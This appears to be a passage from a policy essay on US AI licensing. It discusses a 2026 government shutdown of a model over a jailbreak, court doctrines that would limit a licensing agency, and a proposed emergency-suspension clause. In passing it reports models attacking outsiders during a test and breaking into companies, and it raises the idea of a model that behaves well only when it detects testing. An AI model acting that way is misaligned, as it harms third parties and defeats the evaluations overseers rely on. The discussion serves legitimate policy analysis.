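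Officials could use the allocation power to decide who gets chips, which could in effect create a development licence. That would go further than anything they did in 2026. The survey describes such an aggressive use as unlikely, partly because the Biden administration didn't use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the survey was written before a president had shut down a commercial AI model.

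### The case for acting fast

Kessler told the House that the June letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A Commerce Department spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the aim was to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Sacks said more bluntly that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable.

If officials believed that, they had good reason to act immediately. A new regulation takes months, and an attacker who learned the technique could have used it the same night. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

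An invented example shows that this argument can be strong at first and weaken quickly. Suppose the jailbreak would let attackers do an extra $500 million of damage a day if it was as serious as officials feared, and that losing Fable cost its users $100 million a day. Switching the model off is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that the officials are right. On the first evening, with a warning from a credible company, someone could reasonably have put the chance at 30%. If tests then showed that weaker public models could do the same things, the chance might fall to 2%, and each further day offline would cost users $100 million to prevent an expected $10 million of damage.

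Anthropic reports that in its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both "extraordinarily strong". The company had an obvious interest in making these claims, but if they're accurate, officials had a defensible reason to act on 12 June but a poor one to keep Fable offline until the end of the month. The order also left organisations that were using Mythos 5 to fix their own software without it for two weeks.

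The government's clearance also didn't show that the models were safe in other ways. Less than four weeks after the controls ended, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during the British test. The American officials had been examining whether users could misuse the models, while the British incident concerned what a model did on its own, so the incident doesn't prove that they missed something they had looked for.

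### The critics' case

The Center for American Progress objects less to the first intervention than to the system that grew out of it. Officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could buy it, without a statute or published rules. Spencer Fane adds that Lutnick's final letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The businesses that had built products on Fable had no say at any point. Lutnick also described the government's aim in terms that could cover nearly anything, saying it had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

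A more precise standard was possible. After the controls ended, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little skill it needs and how easily people could find it. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low for going beyond existing tools, because weaker models could do the same, and higher for needing little skill, because it mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Companies shouldn't write the test for their own products without supervision, but a scale like this would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to debate.

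The critics also complain that the government had already been fighting Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed over a contract for classified work. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still contesting that designation in court when the export order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each day showed why the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever".

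That remark makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, and OpenAI had to hold back a model too, even though it had signed its own Pentagon contract. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks's account would explain the difference, since he says Anthropic first refused a request. A court could have settled whether the order was retaliation by examining the department's records, as Judge AliKhan did with the FCC's review of ABC.

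Politicians from both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

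### What remains secret

The public has seen the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The evidence behind it, including any analysis the government did before sending it, is still secret. Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. No one has published the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments either, so outsiders can't tell what would count as breaking them.

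The scores that make a model a "covered frontier model" are classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but a start-up can't look up the threshold while planning a training run. As of August, the White House had refused to publish the framework, and several senators had written to ask what was in it, according to the Center for American Progress. The government knew the names of OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6, but the partners' competitors did not.

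Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a public description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and the exact tests for hacking ability might too. But that reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, the deadline for a decision or the appeals process.

### What this means for a licensing bill

Since June 2026, the US government has had power over model releases through export letters and requests that companies are afraid to refuse. Opponents of licensing usually compare a bill with a government that has no such power, but rejecting every bill would leave the letters and requests in place. A licensing law could therefore limit officials as well as empower them, by making them publish a standard, answer by a deadline and defend a refusal in court.

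A licensing law would add less risk of abuse only if it replaced the government's informal powers. The MONITOR Act would make something like the current practice official. But if a law left export controls untouched, a president who lost an argument before the licensing agency could still have the Commerce Department send a letter invoking those controls. In the starting case, a licence costs $50 billion in delay and $50 billion in expected abuse, so the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 5% to justify it. Suppose the informal system already carries $30 billion of expected abuse. If the new law replaces that system, it adds only $20 billion, and the threshold falls to 3.5%. If the law leaves the system in place, officials have two ways to abuse their power, and the threshold stays at 5%.

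There is also a good argument for leaving the power informal. Its legal basis is weak, each use attracts bad publicity, and the government gave up the Fable controls after 18 days. A statute would remove most of the legal doubt and make refusals routine. Under the informal system, a company can at least threaten to release its model if officials never answer.

Congress could also deal with the problem without requiring licenses. It could decide whether using a model remotely counts as an export, and require the department to publish its reasons and go before a judge within days of any order against a model. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both go further and think the government should be able to block or restrict a dangerous model, provided a statute sets out how.

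## Limit the agency by law and design

A law that lets officials block a dangerous model only works if judges uphold it, and the Supreme Court has changed several of the relevant rules since 2022. Most of the changes make it harder for an agency to expand its own powers. But a June 2026 decision makes it much harder to keep an agency independent of the president.

### What Congress would have to write

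In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Clean Air Act told the agency to find the "best system of emission reduction", which could arguably include such a plan. But under the major questions doctrine, the Court required clearer permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license AI.

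*RTFB*, thezvi's commentary on the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, quotes a paragraph written with the major questions doctrine in mind. The paragraph states that Congress wants the agency to use "any and all of the methods described in this Act" and that courts should read the law broadly. That would probably satisfy the doctrine, but a very broad grant of power raises a problem under a second rule, nondelegation, which forbids Congress to hand over its own power to legislate.

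Nondelegation is a loose limit, and the Supreme Court last used it to strike down a federal law in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, although Congress had set no maximum on the charges that pay for it. For the majority, it was enough that Congress had made clear what policy the FCC must pursue and where its authority ends. A law that licenses models to prevent mass casualties should pass that test. The draft's section on "extremely high-concern" systems is riskier because the agency would decide what the term means, and three justices dissented in the 2025 case because they wanted a stricter rule.

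Courts also used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended that, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If an AI agency claimed that "frontier model" covered a hospital's scheduling software, no judge would have to defer to it. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within the limits. A drafter who worries about overreach should therefore put the definitions in the statute and accept that they will be slow to change.

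The Center for AI Policy's draft tries to limit how far courts and Congress can check the agency. If the agency tightened a definition, a court could weaken the new rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Hardly anyone could prove the absence of such a risk. An agency normally can't reissue a rule that Congress has rejected, but under the draft, changing one threshold by 20% would make it a new rule. Even thezvi, who likes most of the draft, would delete that provision. The draft also asks judges to "amend" any part they find unconstitutional. Judges sometimes read a law narrowly to save it, but they don't write replacements, so they would probably ignore the request.

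### The president's control over the agency

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court's reasoning probably covers any commission that makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases or sues in court. An AI licensing agency would do at least the first two. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency wouldn't have.

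A bill can therefore no longer guarantee an AI regulator's independence by requiring commissioners from both parties, as ControlAI proposes. The president could dismiss all the commissioners from the other party, or one who refused to delay a critic's model.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of commissioners present or a supermajority vote, although the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. That is a serious flaw for an AI licensing agency. Companies can usually carry on as before when an agency can't act, but under a licensing law every application would stall. A president could then stop AI launches by dismissing enough commissioners. The voting rules should therefore apply to refusals and emergency orders, not to approvals.

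### Fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. How much process a company gets depends on what it stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how urgently the government needs to act.

A company that already has a licence is in a much stronger legal position than one applying for its first. Mark and Scher compare two cases from the early 1970s. In one, a Wisconsin university didn't renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't have to give him a reason because he had no claim to the job after the year ended. In the other, Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after accidents without asking who was at fault, and the Court required a hearing before suspension. In real emergencies, officials can act before the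 hearing, as the Court accepted in 1908 when Chicago wanted to destroy food it considered unfit to eat.

One proposal is for AI licences to expire unless renewed, so that no company gains a permanent claim to one. This would help the agency in court, but it would also let officials pressure companies at each renewal, as ABC's trouble over its station licences shows. A licence that lasts until the agency proves a violation is safer for the company and harder for the agency to withdraw.

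### Whether releasing a model is speech

US courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI models count as speech.

The closest case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the government told him he needed an export licence. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the rules let officials refuse permission with no firm deadline and no proper review in court. By then these were Commerce Department export rules, predecessors of the ones used to shut down Fable. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore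 not binding, even on the West Coast.

Mark and Scher infer from it that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody could discuss them number by number. They expect courts to treat a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. Listeners also have rights, so people who want to use a model could sue if the agency refuses to license it.

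If a model is speech, the most important precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state admitted that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure was unfair. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must leave the final decision to a judge who rules promptly. Later cases added that the standards must be clear enough to limit the official's discretion.

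On this basis, Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI models could survive in court. If the safety tests ignored the topics and opinions in a model's answers, the government would only need to show that the tests served an important purpose reasonably well. Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend because they examine what the model writes. The government would need a compelling reason and a rule that restricted little else. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent.

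Mark and Scher expect a law that classified AI research to face a much harder test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could stop a newspaper only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher found one case about secret nuclear research in which the government met a test like that. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. The government could cite bombs that had exploded as evidence of the danger, but it has no comparable evidence about an AI research paper, even after the break-ins of 2026.

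The contrast between models and research seems right, and it is more credible because Mark and Scher would like both policies to survive. But their case for approval rules has some weak points. The 2010 decision concerned people working directly with named terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that they could still say whatever they liked independently. Someone who posts a model's weights publicly isn't working with a terrorist group, even if a terrorist downloads them.

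They also want developers to demonstrate safety before release and the government to justify any refusal, but they don't explain how to reconcile the two. One way is to require the developer to hand over its test results and the agency to then convince a judge that those results show a danger. But a law that required the agency to refuse a licence whenever the results were unclear would be hard to defend under *Freedman*, which is a serious drawback because results are often unclear.

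Courts might never apply *Freedman* so strictly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in parks without following the *Freedman* timetable, because the rules did not depend on what people said there. It still expected clear standards and a route to court. Mark and Scher sensibly advise drafters to assume that the strict version applies. That assumption matters most for open-weight models. The safety argument for licensing is strongest for these models because nobody can recall them, but researchers who publish weights alongside code and papers are also the developers who most resemble Bernstein.

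### Limits on what officials may consider

Some safeguards restrict what an agency can ask about, and the simplest is a statute that narrowly defines which models need a licence. If only general-purpose models above $10^{26}$ operations need one, officials can't demand a licence from a clinic or a newspaper. But a model below that threshold may become dangerous before Congress changes the law to cover it. Congress could let the agency cover a new kind of model for 180 days, or longer if Congress votes to keep the extension.

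Such a lapse would work better than giving Congress a power to overrule the agency. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might override orders against particular models. But since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an official's decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

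With published standards, the 40-person firm could judge whether it had a reasonable chance of a licence before it spent $280 million on training. Published standards would also help to expose unequal treatment. An Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. An AI developer could bring a similar claim, but only if it could show what the agency required of others. If the standards are public, developers will train their models to pass the tests, but the agency can limit this by keeping the test questions secret.

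A ban on license conditions about content would stop the agency from requiring a model to avoid "ideological dogmas" or to praise the president. The ban can't be absolute, because instructions for making a pathogen are content too. A statute could list the exceptions, such as detailed help with weapons that could kill many people, and forbid all other content conditions. This would also help persuade a court that the law restricts no more speech than it has to. But if a new model began talking vulnerable users into suicide, the agency couldn't act without a new law.

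### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on whether officials can undo the release. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the licence could take effect automatically after 30 days, since the agency could still order the developer to switch the model off. Automatic approval is riskier for open weights, which officials can't recall once released, so the law could let the agency ask a judge for one more month if it has found something worrying. That would also make the government responsible for going to court, as *Freedman* requires.

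Deadlines can lead to bad decisions even when the agency meets them. The FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last weeks before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Officials in a hurry may also refuse an application just to be safe, so they should have to explain a refusal at least as fully as an approval.

Requiring an agency to give written reasons makes it harder for the agency to punish a company for its politics. Courts can set aside a decision if the agency's explanation ignores the evidence or relies on factors that Congress didn't intend the agency to consider. Anthropic's letter of June 2026 gave no details of the danger, which left little for a judge to examine. Reasons take time to write. They may also reveal a working jailbreak or a trade secret, so a judge may need to see a fuller version than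 the public does.

An appeal is useful only if it is quick. The Pentagon Papers case took 15 days from the first restraining order to the Supreme Court's decision, while ABC waited seven months for a ruling on its licences. A statute can set the timetable, but a judge who knows little about AI may then have a week to decide whether a model could help start an epidemic. Most judges would probably defer to the agency, which weakens the safeguard, and a few might allow the release of a dangerous model.

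### Money, inspectors and testers

Funding from Congress would keep the agency from depending on fees from the firms it regulates, but every developer waiting for a licence would be stuck if a government shutdown closed the agency. In the autumn of 2025 much of the federal government shut down for 43 days because Congress hadn't passed a budget. Congress could reduce this risk by approving the agency's funding two or three years ahead.

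An independent inspector could check whether the agency treats companies alike and whether officials take calls from the White House about pending applications. Most agencies have an inspector general for such work, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is better protected. It could read the agency's files and publish its findings, but it couldn't overrule a decision, because officials who answer to Congress can't exercise executive power. But each inspector with access to model weights is another target for thieves.

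If one group tests a model and another decides on its licence, it is harder to invent a failure, because an official who wanted to refuse a model that had passed would have to disagree openly with the testers. The Center for AI Policy moved in this direction by including independent auditors in its 2025 draft. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court also allowed a private company to do the calculations for the subsidy fund because the FCC kept the final say. Separate testers could slow down an urgent case, though. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring private verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

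The last safeguard in this group is an expiry date for the whole law, which forces Congress to review how officials have used their power even if nobody sues. But Congress can let a useful law expire by accident. In July 2023 the federal rules on security at high-risk chemical plants expired because a single senator blocked a quick vote to extend them. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites, and two years later Congress still hadn't restored it. Congress could limit the damage from a lapse in the licensing power by setting a five-year term and keeping the registration and incident reporting requirements in force afterward.

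### Speed against restraint

Nearly all of these safeguards take time, and an AI agency would have less time than most agencies. Mark and Scher add up the ordinary steps for making a federal rule. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. That comes to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The steps they list for this approval add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208.

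They would have Congress exempt the agency from all three procedures, which gives up too much. Public comment lets a university or start-up point out that a proposed test would mistakenly catch its harmless model, and an agency that skipped it would make more mistakes and lose more lawsuits. Agencies can already skip it for "good cause", and did so for about a third of their rules, according to a 2012 government survey that Mark and Scher cite. But in 2022 a judge struck down the mask requirement for planes and trains partly because health officials had misused that exception. A better compromise would let the AI agency issue a rule immediately but have it expire after nine months unless the agency has put it through public comment.

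The same idea works for orders against a single model, where officials can act first and justify themselves within days. American surveillance law already lets the attorney general start wiretapping a suspected spy without a warrant in an emergency, but he or she must apply to a special court within seven days. That court also shows that judges can handle secret evidence quickly. Critics would say it has approved nearly every government request, so a fast secret hearing is a weaker check than a slow public one.

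### Redrafting an emergency clause

Section 16 of the Responsible Advanced AI Act ends its list of emergency powers with an open-ended clause that would let the government "take any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" if the agency's head thought them necessary to counter an imminent major security risk. The clause doesn't require published evidence or a hearing, and it doesn't limit the number of companies affected.

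The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act shows what a narrower power could look like. The Commerce Secretary could immediately suspend one developer's model, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on materially the same facts. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. This process would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

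This is a big improvement, but it has two gaps. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, and the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. The entire 18-day shutdown of Fable would have fit within those 45 days. Officials could also avoid the limits by giving a different reason, such as a model's threat to America's lead over China.

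A redraft of section 16 could borrow from this text and close both gaps:

1. The administrator may order a named developer to suspend the training, use or release of a named model. She must first find in writing, from stated evidence, that the model creates a serious risk, within 30 days, of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. She must also find that no milder restriction would be enough.
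2. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. Within 24 hours the administrator must give her finding and evidence to the developer and to the federal district court in Washington, under seal if necessary.
3. The court must rule within seven days. It must lift the order unless the government shows substantial evidence for the finding.
4. The order lapses after 14 days. The court may extend it by up to 30 days at a time if the government shows that the danger continues. The administrator may not issue a second order on the same facts.
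5. No order may depend on the opinions of a model or its developer. Nobody may seize weights or equipment without a warrant.
6. The administrator must send the order to Congress within three days and publish it within 30, leaving out only what would help an attacker.
7. No official may use any other law to suspend a model on grounds of safety or national security.

The first paragraph refers to a serious risk rather than a probable disaster, because a 5% chance of catastrophe may be enough reason to switch off a model for two weeks. "Substantial evidence" is also a fairly low standard, well short of proof that the danger is more likely than not. If this clause had applied in June 2026, officials could still have shut down Fable on the evening of 12 June. But a judge would have ruled by 19 June, after hearing Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things. If that evidence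 had persuaded her, customers would have had the model back 12 days earlier.

The limits would also leave out some real dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July probably didn't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion, so this clause wouldn't have allowed anyone to stop them during the attack. It also wouldn't cover a model that was helping a group make a pathogen for release in six months, or a danger that experts strongly suspect but can't document, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

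The redraft also leaves a gap when a danger spreads faster than officials can issue orders. Suppose someone posted a simple method for making any good open-weight model able to design weapons. The original clause would let the government halt a whole class of models and restrict access to chips, while the redraft would make it act against one developer at a time.

A looser trigger would cover more of these cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July 2026, has a trigger that is tighter in one respect. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Officials might therefore have to wait for the disaster. The redraft does need the bill's requirement that developers keep the technical ability to throttle or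 shut down their models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill appeared days after news that a model had hacked another AI company.

Suppose the limits prevent $10 billion of expected abuse over ten years, and a danger the agency could not stop because of them would cost $1 trillion. The limits are worth having if the chance of such a danger in that time is below 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 3% should want a broader power for the worst cases. Congress could provide one by letting the president halt a whole class of models for seven days, and for longer only if both houses vote to continue. A week should be long enough for Congress to act in a real emergency, since it authorised the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
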